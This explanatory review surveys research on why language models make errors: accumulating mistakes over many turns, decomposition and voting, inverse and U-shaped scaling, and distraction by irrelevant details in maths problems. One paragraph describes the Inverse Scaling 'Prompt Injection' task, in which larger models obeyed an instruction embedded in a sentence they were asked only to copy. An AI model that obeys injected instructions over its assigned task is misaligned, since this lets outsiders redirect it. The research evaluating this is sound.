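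Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn, even without reasoning. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of having made no mistakes after 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50 percent until turn 69. Accuracy on individual turns was falling, even though each turn was scored only on whether the model correctly updated its previous total, so earlier mistakes weren't counted again.

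The drop in accuracy had two likely causes, the growing length of the text and the errors in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with no errors in the history, so length accounted for some of the drop. It fell further when the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they too became less accurate when it had some.

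Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong totals may be another wrong total. They also estimate that 20 to 48 percent of agent failures on three more realistic benchmarks looked similar, though they had to judge these cases by hand from the agents' records.

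In thinking mode, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Prompting ordinary models to work step by step did not remove the effect of earlier errors. When models were asked to recheck their earlier totals, Gemma 3 improved at first but used up its context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

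Deleting all but the most recent turns helped models that didn't reason. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea of a resource limit, because the error shrinks when the model has less text to process. The success of thinking mode is also ambiguous. The extra computation may have helped, but so may the models' different training or the software's removal of their old reasoning from the history.

Reasoning lets a model carry out more steps in one reply. When Sinha and colleagues asked for many additions at once and required 80 percent accuracy, even the largest models managed no more than about six without writing out their reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 and GPT-5 completed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made roughly one mistake per 10,000 additions. In their test with Gemma 3, a vote among short answers that used as many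 tokens as reasoning brought only a small gain.

### When the steps are too small

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applies the million-move method to Checkers Jumping, another of the Apple puzzles. Red checkers fill the left of a row and blue ones the right, with one gap between them. The two colours must swap sides by sliding forward into the gap or jumping over a single checker of the other colour. With 15 checkers on each side, this takes 255 moves, the same as Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

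The prompt again supplied a winning strategy, and the model made one move per call. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, completed the puzzle:

| Checkers on each side | One move per call | With a vote on each move | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

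Voting worked almost perfectly at 14 and 16 and never at 15 and 17. This happened because mistakes clustered on a few positions, and voting fails where the model usually makes the same mistake, as it did on the trap question. The typical mistake was clerical. When writing out the new position, GPT-5.2 added a checker to a long run of identical ones, while OpenAI's o4-mini tended to leave one out.

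Pushkin and Abbé made the steps larger again where the model's answers disagreed. The software prompted the model for eight moves instead of one, from both the current position and the one before, and combined the predictions for the move in question. On the hardest move with 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started there and every time when it started two moves earlier. So it could make the move, but the one-move split had hidden this. The larger steps used about five times as many tokens as voting at 13 checkers a side and about 21 times as many at 17, so part of the gain could come from the larger budget. However, extra votes alone would probably not have made the runs at 15 and 17 succeed.

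Splitting a task keeps earlier mistakes out of the model's context and makes voting practical, but it can also remove information that would have prevented a mistake. An error that remains after both decomposition and voting may still disappear when the model is given a slightly longer stretch of the task.

### Who supplies the plan?

In the million-move run, people chose the procedure, split it into moves, and wrote the software that passed along each position and counted the votes. The model had to read three lists of numbers and apply a two-line rule, which can be followed without knowing why it works. The run arguably shows that GPT-4.1-mini can carry out the steps, but not that it could work them out itself.

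Meyerson and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish insight from execution and say that they tested execution. They add that models most often suggest the same procedure when they aren't given one. Lawsen's models could also write a program for the whole puzzle. Both facts show that models have a plan available, but not that they could have invented it, because explanations of the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and online. Shojaee and colleagues compare a model that uses a program to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam.

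The objection is weaker as a defence of the original conclusion. Shojaee and colleagues had already given the models the algorithm, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size, so the lack of a plan was not the main obstacle on the Tower of Hanoi. The million-move run, though it used a different model, suggests that the obstacle was carrying out the plan reliably over hundreds of moves. In river crossing, however, the difficulty lies in finding a safe sequence, so splitting the puzzle into the right moves would already solve it.

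Models can also split tasks themselves. They commonly do this when they reason through a problem in writing, deciding what to do next as they go. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had copies of GPT-4.1-mini break multiplication problems into two simpler parts, vote on the proposed splits, and repeat this up to five levels deep. With more votes, accuracy rose to 100 percent on five-digit numbers and 95 percent on six-digit numbers. This is some evidence that models can find the steps themselves, though people chose the scheme of splitting in two, and there are well-known ways to divide up long multiplication.

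A third option is to have a conventional program do the planning. The language model describes the puzzle in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and the program searches for the moves. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* reports that a method built around PDDL raised success rates on the Tower of Hanoi from 73 to 91 percent for GPT-5-mini and from 34 to 40 percent for GPT-5. But it lowered them from 76 to 68 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 78 to 20 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A tool that removes search mistakes can still make the whole system less accurate, perhaps because a small error in the description gives the program the wrong problem to solve.

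An experimenter could separate planning from execution by giving the same model a new puzzle three times: with no mention of steps, with an instruction to devise its own steps, and with steps that a person has worked out. If the model succeeds only with the person's steps, it can execute a plan but can't find one. If it fails even with those, at least one step is too hard or the steps are too small.

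## Do errors shrink as models get larger?

Larger language models make fewer mistakes on most tasks. To find exceptions, a group of researchers ran a public contest in 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, with up to $100,000 for a task on which models get worse as they grow. (The same term now also covers the harm that longer reasoning sometimes does.)

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 submissions, 11 of which won third prizes of $5,000. No task won a larger prize, mostly because no entrant showed convincingly that failing their task would have serious consequences in practice. The organisers tested each task on both public and private models so that contestants couldn't win by exploiting the quirks of one company's models. Because any task with a faulty answer key would show inverse scaling, they also paid people to answer a sample of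 questions from each winning task, and these people agreed with the key at least 98 percent of the time.

One of the winners, NeQA, takes ordinary quiz questions and inserts the word "not". For example, one question is what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models did about as well as guessing. Many larger ones did worse, apparently because they answered the original question and ignored the "not". The experimenters scored the models by the probability they gave to each possible answer, so the models could not reason in writing first.

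McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes, and sort the 11 tasks accordingly:

| Proposed cause | Tasks | Example | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | 4 | Redefine π as 462. What is its first digit? | 4 | 3 |
| The model imitates human mistakes | 1 | If John has a pet, John has a dog. John has no dog. Does it follow that John has no pet? | Yes | No |
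| The model does an easier, similar task (a distractor task) | 4 | What is a beagle not a type of? | Pigeon | Dog |
| Correct examples in the prompt suggest the wrong rule | 2 | In ten examples, every good bet wins and every bad one loses. Then a bad bet wins. Was it the right decision? | No | Yes |

A small model can score high on a task without being able to do it. In Modus Tollens, the task about John's pets, the right answer to every question is "Yes", so a model that always prefers "Yes" scores 100 percent without using any logic. Most of the small models scored close to 100 percent, and most of the large ones scored close to zero.

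Some failures also occur only in models with an ability that small models lack. In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalise a sentence, even if the sentence contains an instruction, such as to list the Seven Dwarves. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentence. Performance rose as larger models learned to copy, then fell as the largest increasingly obeyed the instruction inside the sentence instead.

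### When the curve turns back up

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the original contest. With it included, four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy improved steadily on one. On the other six, accuracy followed a U shape, falling and then rising again as the models grew.

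The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent on six of the tasks, where guessing would score about 50. The last two columns show results for the 540B model when its prompt contained one solved example, either with just the answer or with written reasoning.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | 540B, solved example | 540B, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA (the beagle) | 44 | 46 | 29 | 40 | 62 | 89 |
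| Redefine (π as 462) | 72 | 65 | 57 | 44 | 65 | 71 |
| Into the Unknown (choosing which new fact would help) | 50 | 50 | 36 | 37 | 48 | 83 |
| Modus Tollens (John's pets) | 100 | 0 | 58 | 76 | 78 | 100 |
| Hindsight Neglect (the bets) | 47 | 20 | 45 | 88 | 87 | 97 |
| Sig Figs (rounding to significant figures) | 41 | 38 | 27 | 60 | 73 | 33 |

On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the 540B model still did worse than the 1B model, although the 1B model's perfect score on Modus Tollens means little. The label "U-shaped" therefore often overstates the recovery, and the 540B model did clearly better than the 1B model only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. Each curve has just four points, so the upturn often depends on a single model, and the labels are somewhat arbitrary. For example, PaLM's error on Prompt Injection also fell at the last step, yet Wei and colleagues count that task among the four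 that still showed inverse scaling.

Giving the model a solved example changed the scaling curves of those four tasks to U-shaped or flat. For this result, each question came with a different, randomly chosen example, and the choice of example mattered. On one of the tasks, which asks the model to break a repeating pattern of symbols, the 540B model got 24.4 percent of questions right with varied examples but 0.2 percent with one fixed example.

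Written reasoning helped more on most tasks. On NeQA it raised the 540B model's accuracy from 62 to 89 percent, with the same parameters and the same solved example. So the network could handle "not", and much of its error was resource-limited, caused by too few reasoning tokens. But part of the gain may have come from the added reasoning in the example making the question clearer. On Sig Figs, reasoning cut accuracy from 73 to 33 percent. It's unclear how much of that loss came from a change in scoring, which now required the model to write its final answer in exactly the right form.

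### The distractor-task account

Wei and colleagues offer what they call a speculative explanation for the U shape, in which each task contains a true task and an easier distractor task. On NeQA, the distractor task is to say what a beagle is, ignoring the "not". A small model can do neither task, so it guesses and scores about 50 percent. A medium-sized model can tell that a beagle is a dog, so it chooses "dog" and scores below 50 percent. A large model can also apply the "not", so its score rises again. McKenzie and colleagues compare doing the distractor task to a habit psychologists have described in people, who sometimes answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing.

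On this account, medium-sized models should do worse than chance because they are competently doing the wrong task. PaLM 62B's score of 29 percent on NeQA fits this well, since random guessing on its 300 questions would almost never produce a score that low.

The account fits some other tasks less well. The 1B model should have been guessing, but it scored 72 percent on Redefine and 93 percent on a task that asks for an exact copy of a sentence with a mistake in it, so small models could already do much of the true task. Memorised text is a likelier explanation for the larger models' results. Copying "prios" is easy for a model that doesn't assign a high probability to "priors", and gets harder as that probability rises.

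Wei and colleagues didn't test their explanation. They point out that measuring a model's skill at the distractor task alone wouldn't be enough to test it, since the two tasks may affect each other. McKenzie and colleagues think the explanation makes it plausible that larger models recover on distractor tasks and misleading examples. They find recovery harder to predict for memorised text and imitated mistakes, because larger models also learn those patterns more thoroughly.

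### Newer models

GPT-4, released in 2023, did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown, Hindsight Neglect and the simple algebra questions on which PaLM had improved steadily. It did badly on Memo Trap, scoring below every GPT-3 model. That task asks for a familiar saying with a changed ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

By mid-2025 at least two of the tasks were nearly solved. Gema and colleagues ran nine of them on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini, and most of the models were almost perfect on Hindsight Neglect and the algebra questions, however long they reasoned. Some of this progress may come from later models being trained on the questions, which the organisers had published, rather than from size or reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the whole contest on models from 2026.

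Inverse scaling has since appeared elsewhere. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models make better forecasts by the Brier score, a common measure for yes-or-no predictions, but worse ones by CRPS, which scores a forecast's whole spread of possible values. The models' outputs were the same in both cases, so whether errors appeared to shrink or grow depended on the measure. The paper attributes the decline in CRPS performance to overcommitment and finds that it persists in the most capable models tested.

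### Small models ahead on ordinary questions

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones, in 31 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. The test used 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of them (7.7 percent), small models outperformed large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

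Hakim's explanation is that large models write too much and talk themselves into mistakes. To test it, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three different prompts:

| Prompt | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Be brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Give only the answer | 69.5% | 61.7% |

Asking the large models to be brief raised their accuracy by 26.3 points. It also put them ahead of the small models on the mathematics and science problems, though those sets contained only 13 and 11 problems.

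Hakim tried the shorter prompts only on problems where large models had already done badly. Some of those failures were due to chance, so the large models would tend to do better on a second attempt even if the shorter prompts didn't help. Suppose that four large models each have an 80 percent chance of solving any problem, that 19 small models each have a 70 percent chance, and that each result is independent. (The study's list of models contains 19 with up to 10 billion parameters and four with at least 70 billion, although the text gives 10 and 11.) The small models would still lead by more than 5 percentage points on about 22 percent of problems, and the large models would average 53 percent on those problems. On a second independent attempt, the large models would average 80 percent, a gain of 27 points with no change in ability.

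These invented figures are only an illustration, since real models tend to fail on the same problems, but they show that selection alone can produce a gain as large as Hakim's. His models always chose the most likely token, so rerunning the standard prompt would mostly have reproduced the same mistakes. Any change of wording could have led to different answers, some of them correct. A fair test would have used a reworded prompt that didn't mention length, or tried the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems.

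Other choices also exaggerate the effect. Hakim picked the four large models partly because they showed the problem strongly, so he accepts that the reduction in the gap is an upper bound. Two of the four had fewer than 70 billion parameters, his own threshold for "large". Answers were limited to 512 tokens, and the scoring software marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a final choice, which penalises long answers even when the reasoning is sound. In a random sample of 200 responses, the software identified the final choice correctly in 98.5 percent, but its mistakes would be more common among the 115 problems, because misreading a large model's answer makes a problem more likely to be included.

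The large models' recovery still suggests that they could solve many of these problems, but it is much weaker evidence that brevity caused the recovery.

### Small models ahead on images

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, made a similar search among vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared 19 models, pairing smaller and larger ones within each of four families, on categories of question such as jigsaw puzzles or organic chemistry. They recorded inverse scaling when the smaller model in a pair answered at least five more questions correctly than the larger one, in a category of at least 20 questions.

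Saxena and colleagues found that the smaller model led by at least five questions in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. The larger model led by at least that much in 5,000. Some of the 375 reversals would arise by chance in so many comparisons. After a statistical correction for this, 16 remained significant, against 2,478 results in the larger model's favour. When the researchers repeated six of the strongest reversals on different hardware, the lead changed by up to 11 questions in either direction. Nearly half of the 375 had a lead of only five to seven questions, so many of them could vanish on a second run. Reversals were also rare between the smallest and largest models in a family, with nine in 666 comparisons.

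The six strongest cases seem to be real, since the smaller model kept its lead in all of them when the experimenters changed the order of the options. But the smaller model wasn't always good at the task. One category asks whether a camera is moving left or right, so guessing would get half the questions right. On the repeat run, Qwen3-VL got 51.9 percent right with 2 billion parameters and 24.1 percent with 32 billion. The small model did about as well as guessing. Reversing the large model's answers would have given 76 percent, so it must have picked up something about the direction of movement. Perhaps it reported which way the objects moved across the frame, which is opposite to the camera. This looks like a distractor task, though the benchmark wasn't designed to include one.

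In another case, a jigsaw task, a model with 4 billion parameters clearly outperformed one with 30 billion, scoring 84 percent against 60. But the larger model was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case about 3 billion. It therefore did less computation per token than the smaller model. When Saxena and colleagues required the larger model to use at least twice as many parameters per token as the smaller one, the smaller model was still clearly better in 239 of 8,214 comparisons.

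They then asked both models in every case to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. The smaller model still led by at least five questions in 96 cases, about a quarter of the total, while the larger model now led by at least five in 101. On average, the larger models gained 5.2 percentage points and the smaller ones lost 3.9.

Selection is a problem here too, because Saxena and colleagues chose cases that the smaller model had won. Any second test should therefore bring the two models closer together, with the larger model improving and the smaller one getting worse, and both happened. The researchers didn't repeat all 375 cases without reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the change came from reasoning and how much from chance. The 96 surviving cases are less open to this doubt because the smaller model's lead held up on a second test,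 although only 18 were individually significant after correction.

The lead remained after reasoning in over 40 percent of cases on two benchmarks that depend heavily on seeing details correctly, and in under 8 percent on a test of university-level knowledge. Saxena and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with what a model has already recognised in an image, and helps less when the model hasn't extracted the answer from the image. They haven't tested this, but it would fit a data limit.

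### Why size is a less clean test than reasoning length

A larger network does more computation in each pass, but it usually differs from a smaller one in several other ways. McKenzie and colleagues count a model as larger if its training used more compute, whether for more parameters or more text. The smallest PaLM model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the other three on 780 billion, so the first two points on every PaLM curve differ in training data as well as model size. In two of the vision families, the larger models also have a different component for reading images. McKenzie and colleagues weren't sure that GPT-4 belonged in the same series as GPT-3.

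The contest provides evidence that training affects performance separately from size. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models at 15 points during training. Each network stayed the same size, so it did the same amount of computation per token throughout. On NeQA, Hindsight Neglect and the pattern-breaking task, models of every size got worse as training went on. A shortage of computation can't explain that, because an earlier version of the same network had done better with the same amount. The networks had presumably learned something that hurt their performance, such as a strong tendency to continue patterns.

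Training can also remove errors. Suppose a large model handles "not" in sentences beginning "A beagle is not", and a small one doesn't. The small model may have had too few layers to apply the negation after recognising "beagle", which would be a shortage of computation. Or it may have represented "a beagle is not" almost exactly like "a beagle is", and the larger model learned to distinguish them, in which case training repaired a defect. Both explanations would produce the same rise in accuracy.

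Generating reasoning tokens doesn't change a model's parameters. PaLM 540B went from 62 to 89 percent on NeQA when it wrote out its reasoning, so whatever it needed to handle negation was already in the network. A larger model's success, by contrast, shows only that some network can learn the task. However, longer reasoning can distract the model, since it reads what it writes.

Huginn would avoid both problems because its repeated rounds add computation without adding parameters or text. An experimenter could ask it about the beagle and see whether running more rounds corrects the answer.

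## Why do irrelevant details and changed wording cause mistakes?

A language model that can solve a school mathematics problem may get it wrong when someone adds an irrelevant sentence. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this with a test called GSM-IC. The researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and wrote many versions of each with one irrelevant sentence added. In one problem, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year (the answer is $48). The added sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys a new shampoo and moisturiser every ten months.

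OpenAI's Codex solved the original problem. With the neighbour added, it charged Maria for twelve bars and answered $96. When asked to split the problem into smaller questions first, it applied the neighbour's ten months to Maria and answered $960. The table gives Codex's accuracy on the 100 original problems and on a random sample of 4,000 altered ones:

| How Codex answered | Original problems | With an irrelevant sentence |
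|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 95.0% | 72.4% |
| Vote among 20 step-by-step answers | 96.0% | 88.1% |
| Smaller questions, one answer | 94.0% | 77.5% |
| Smaller questions, vote among 20 answers | 99.0% | 93.4% |
| A program, with Python doing the arithmetic | 83.0% | 54.4% |

Voting on step-by-step answers reduced the loss in accuracy from 23 percentage points to 8, so most of the loss came from errors that changed from sample to sample. Adding the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" to the prompt helped less, raising the accuracy of single answers from 72.4 to 77.8 percent. A worked example that contained an irrelevant sentence raised it to 76.8 percent.

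Added sentences caused more mistakes when they looked relevant. Codex got 63 percent of problems right when the added sentence was on the same topic as the problem, and 81 percent when it was about something else, such as a person's shoe size. A sentence about a relative or neighbour of somebody in the problem also caused more mistakes than one about a stranger.

Shi and colleagues report that when Codex answered each version once, it got every tested version right for only 6 of the 100 problems. This is a strict standard, because the sample contained about 40 versions of each problem, and a model with an independent 72 percent chance on each version would almost never get all 40 right.

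### The kiwi problem

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. They also made a version called GSM-NoOp, which adds a clause that seems to matter but doesn't. ("No-op" is a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing.)

In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

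| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, over 65 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe language models' reasoning as "more akin to sophisticated pattern matching". They hypothesise that the models reproduce steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. That data presumably includes many problems where the solver has to subtract damaged or rejected fruit.

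Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to help the models with worked examples. The prompt contained either eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause, or eight different problems whose solutions ignored an irrelevant clause. Llama3-8B and Phi-3 did not recover in either condition, although some weaker models improved considerably in the first. The researchers infer that neither examples nor further training will easily fix this weakness.

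The part about training seems too pessimistic. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems with strong distractors, and the models improved even on problems unlike those in the training set. In the same study, irrelevant details led models to choose wrong steps and also to make more arithmetic mistakes.

Some GSM-NoOp problems are also less clear-cut than the kiwi problem. One asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer is $60, because the donation doesn't change what the food cost. Both o1 models answered $39, the difference in cost for the food left after the donation. The word "if" makes the donation part of the question, and plenty of people would probably take it into account too.

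### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh and colleagues also counted the smaller drop in accuracy from new names and numbers as evidence against logical reasoning, since a student who understood the kiwi problem would still solve it if Oliver had picked 47 kiwis on Friday. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated this comparison with 20 of the original 25 models, all open-weight and none larger than 27 billion parameters. They did not test the irrelevant-clause problems, so their results don't affect the kiwi finding.

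All 50 versions of a hard problem tend to be hard, so Długosz and colleagues used a mixed-effects analysis, which gives each problem its own level of difficulty and then estimates whether the new versions are harder than the original. Only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Twenty tests would produce about one false alarm by chance, and after a correction for this, only the drop for Microsoft's phi-2 remained significant.

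A drop can be real even if it isn't statistically significant. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the new versions, and scores fell by about 5 percentage points on average. Twenty coin tosses would almost never be so one-sided. However, all the models were tested on the same 100 originals, so if those happened to be easy or had appeared in many training sets, every model's score would have shifted in the same direction.

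The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They also tested four other prompt formats, two with the worked examples rewritten in plain language and two that asked for Python code. In five of the eight models, the drop was not significant in any of these formats.

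This does not always mean that the new format helped. With the two plain-language formats, Llama-3-8B's score on the original problems fell from 55 percent to 21 and 16 percent, partly because it often gave no answer. Its score on the new versions could not be much lower than that.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had answered an earlier statistical criticism by arguing that significance tests are irrelevant. They think a solver who understands a problem should get every version right, so any variation in results between versions counts against the solver. This standard is strict because it treats an occasional slip as a lack of understanding. They accept that people slip too, but think this is very rare on problems this easy.

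A model can answer the same question differently the second time, so ICBench subtracts this ordinary disagreement from its scores. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this variation by sending GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 an identical logic prompt again. Their scores were about 93 to 96 percent, where a perfectly stable model would score 100.

### Newer models

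Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered the same 100 problems in several ways, each at up to five levels of severity. The changes included paraphrases, typos, irrelevant sentences, padding, and contradictory instructions. Golsefid counted a model as collapsing if its accuracy fell below 80 percent of its score on the unaltered problems.

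GPT-4o-mini collapsed when Golsefid added irrelevant sentences, even at the mildest level, and also when she padded the problems. The other three models, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4-mini, did not collapse under either change. Paraphrasing didn't make any of the four collapse. Phi4-mini's result is surprising because it was the weakest model on the unaltered problems, at 72 percent, and it collapsed when the text contained typing errors. Resistance to distraction evidently doesn't depend only on general ability.

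These distractors may have been easier to ignore than those in GSM-NoOp. Golsefid used a language model to check that each added sentence was irrelevant, which would tend to remove the most tempting ones. GSM-NoOp's clause about small kiwis, by contrast, describes the fruit the solver has to count.

The strongest models of late 2026 appear to have no published GSM-NoOp results. The closest evidence comes from logic puzzles with irrelevant rules. *QMFOL* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on its high setting lost less accuracy than most other models as the number of irrelevant rules rose to 20. In a further test on Qwen3-32B, nearly all of the accuracy loss came from the content of the rules rather than the extra length.

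In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most open-weight models coped with 32 irrelevant rules in a puzzle that needed four steps of deduction. Qwen3.5-9B made no mistakes even with 128 irrelevant rules, but a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model built for reasoning, fell to 65 percent accuracy with 64.

Distractors do more harm when a model has to search a text for its answer. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 11 existing benchmarks after adding passages written to resemble useful material. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 percent on competition mathematics, but from 87.3 to 37.4 percent on MuSiQue, where the model has to combine facts from several passages. A mathematics problem contains everything the solver needs, so a strong model can work out that the extra passage is unnecessary. That is harder when the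 answer could be in any of the passages.

### Do reasoning models take noise too seriously?

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models as agents that talk to users and operate software tools. They introduced contradictory user requests, tool error messages, misleading tool results and other faults, while keeping each task solvable. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8 percent, but much of this drop had little to do with irrelevant details. Tools that failed outright reduced accuracy the most, and superfluous information was among the milder problems.

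Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models were generally less robust than models that answered without reasoning. They read the reasoning models' work and found that the models often treated noise as an important signal and built an elaborate argument around it. They attribute this to training data from which developers have removed all noise.

The comparison between the two groups is weak because they didn't contain all the same models. Seven models appear in both, once with reasoning and once without. On one set of simulated service tasks, five of these seven lost a smaller share of their successes to tool faults when they reasoned. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell by 32 percent without reasoning and by 22 percent with it. Results on search questions were mixed. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably protect an agent from noise, but these figures don't show that it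 makes an agent more vulnerable.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these mistakes, and the effect of more computation should differ under each. The predictions in this table are rough because each explanation has stronger and weaker forms.

| Explanation | If the model reasons for longer | If it votes over many samples | If the prompt warns it |
|---|---|---|---|
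| Pattern matching: "smaller" triggers a subtraction, as in similar training problems | Little change | Little change if the pattern is strong | Little change |
| Arithmetic load: more or larger numbers cause slips | Fewer errors | Fewer errors | Little change |
| Losing track: the model confuses which number belongs to what | Fewer errors if it lists the quantities | Fewer errors if the confusions vary | Some improvement |
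| Cooperative reading: the model assumes that every stated detail matters | Little change, or more errors | Little change | Far fewer errors |

Arithmetic load plausibly explains part of the drop with new numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked Gemma2-9B's written calculations and found that 98.9 percent were correct on the original problems and 98.3 percent on the new ones. They concluded that arithmetic was not the main difficulty. But if a problem needs four calculations, that difference alone would lower the share of correct answers by about 2 percentage points, and Długosz and colleagues measured a total drop of only 3.4 points for this model. The clearest case is phi-2, which lost 20 points on the new problems in the original format but had no significant loss when it wrote Python code for a computer to run.

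Arithmetic errors are a much weaker explanation for the effect of irrelevant details. Codex lost 29 points on GSM-IC even when Python did its arithmetic. In the kiwi problem, both models calculated correctly, since 44 + 58 + 83 is 185, but they should not have subtracted the five smaller kiwis.

Codex's mistakes about the soap are consistent with losing track of quantities. One answer left out the fact that a bar lasts two months, and another used her neighbour's ten months for Maria. Losing track of quantities would also explain why sentences about relatives and neighbours lower accuracy more than sentences about strangers. Voting helped a great deal, as this explanation predicts. Splitting the problem into smaller questions also helped, especially on problems that needed more than two steps, where it raised accuracy from 71 to 82 percent.

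Długosz and colleagues suggest the same explanation for Google's small gemma-2b, because its drop in score on the new problems disappeared when the worked examples listed the known quantities before the solution. The evidence is thin, because most of the drop disappeared only because the model got worse at the original problems. With the new format, its score on the originals fell from 19 to 12 percent, while its score on the new problems rose only from 12.0 to 14.5 percent.

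The kiwi error probably comes from pattern matching or cooperative reading, since neither arithmetic nor losing track explains it. People normally assume that what others tell them is relevant, a principle central to the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. School problems reinforce this habit because they seldom include numbers the student doesn't need. A cooperative reader might conclude that Oliver's small kiwis don't count, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention them. That reader would be interpreting the task differently from the experimenter, which is one of Stanovich and West's alternatives to irrationality.

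The warning in GSM-IC is the most direct test of cooperative reading, because it removes the reason to assume that every detail matters. It recovered about a quarter of the loss in both Codex and GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions, so Codex's lack of such training probably did not limit the effect. A quarter is more than arithmetic load would predict, but the warning should have recovered more if cooperative reading were the main cause. Better prompting helped even less in Lee and colleagues' tests on longer material. With the look-alike passages, it raised a small Qwen3 model's average score only from 24.6 to 25.0, while training that rewarded the model for finding the useful information raised it to 33.4.

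Golsefid's results indirectly support cooperative reading. When a problem had an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini pointed this out only 7 to 8 percent of the time. Otherwise they mostly calculated an answer as if the question made sense. The same models noticed missing information over 90 percent of the time, perhaps because a missing number leaves them with nothing to calculate. However, a model that merely followed a familiar procedure would behave the same way.

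The two explanations also overlap. A model trained only on problems in which every detail matters would learn to use every detail, and we could call that either a pattern or an assumption. The practical difference is whether the model can drop the habit when it has reason to. An experimenter could test this with two versions of the kiwi problem, one adding that Oliver keeps the five small kiwis and one in which the five are rotten and he throws them away. A cooperative reader would answer 190 to the first and 185 to the second. A model that subtracts whenever inferior fruit is mentioned would answer 185 to both, while one that had learned to ignore every such clause would answer 190 to both.

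Voting across several sampled answers would be informative here too. It removed most of the harm from the sentences added in GSM-IC, but many of those were obviously irrelevant. On the kiwi problem, two very different models gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that voting might only confirm it. Mirzadeh and colleagues scored one answer per question, so their results can't show whether voting would help.

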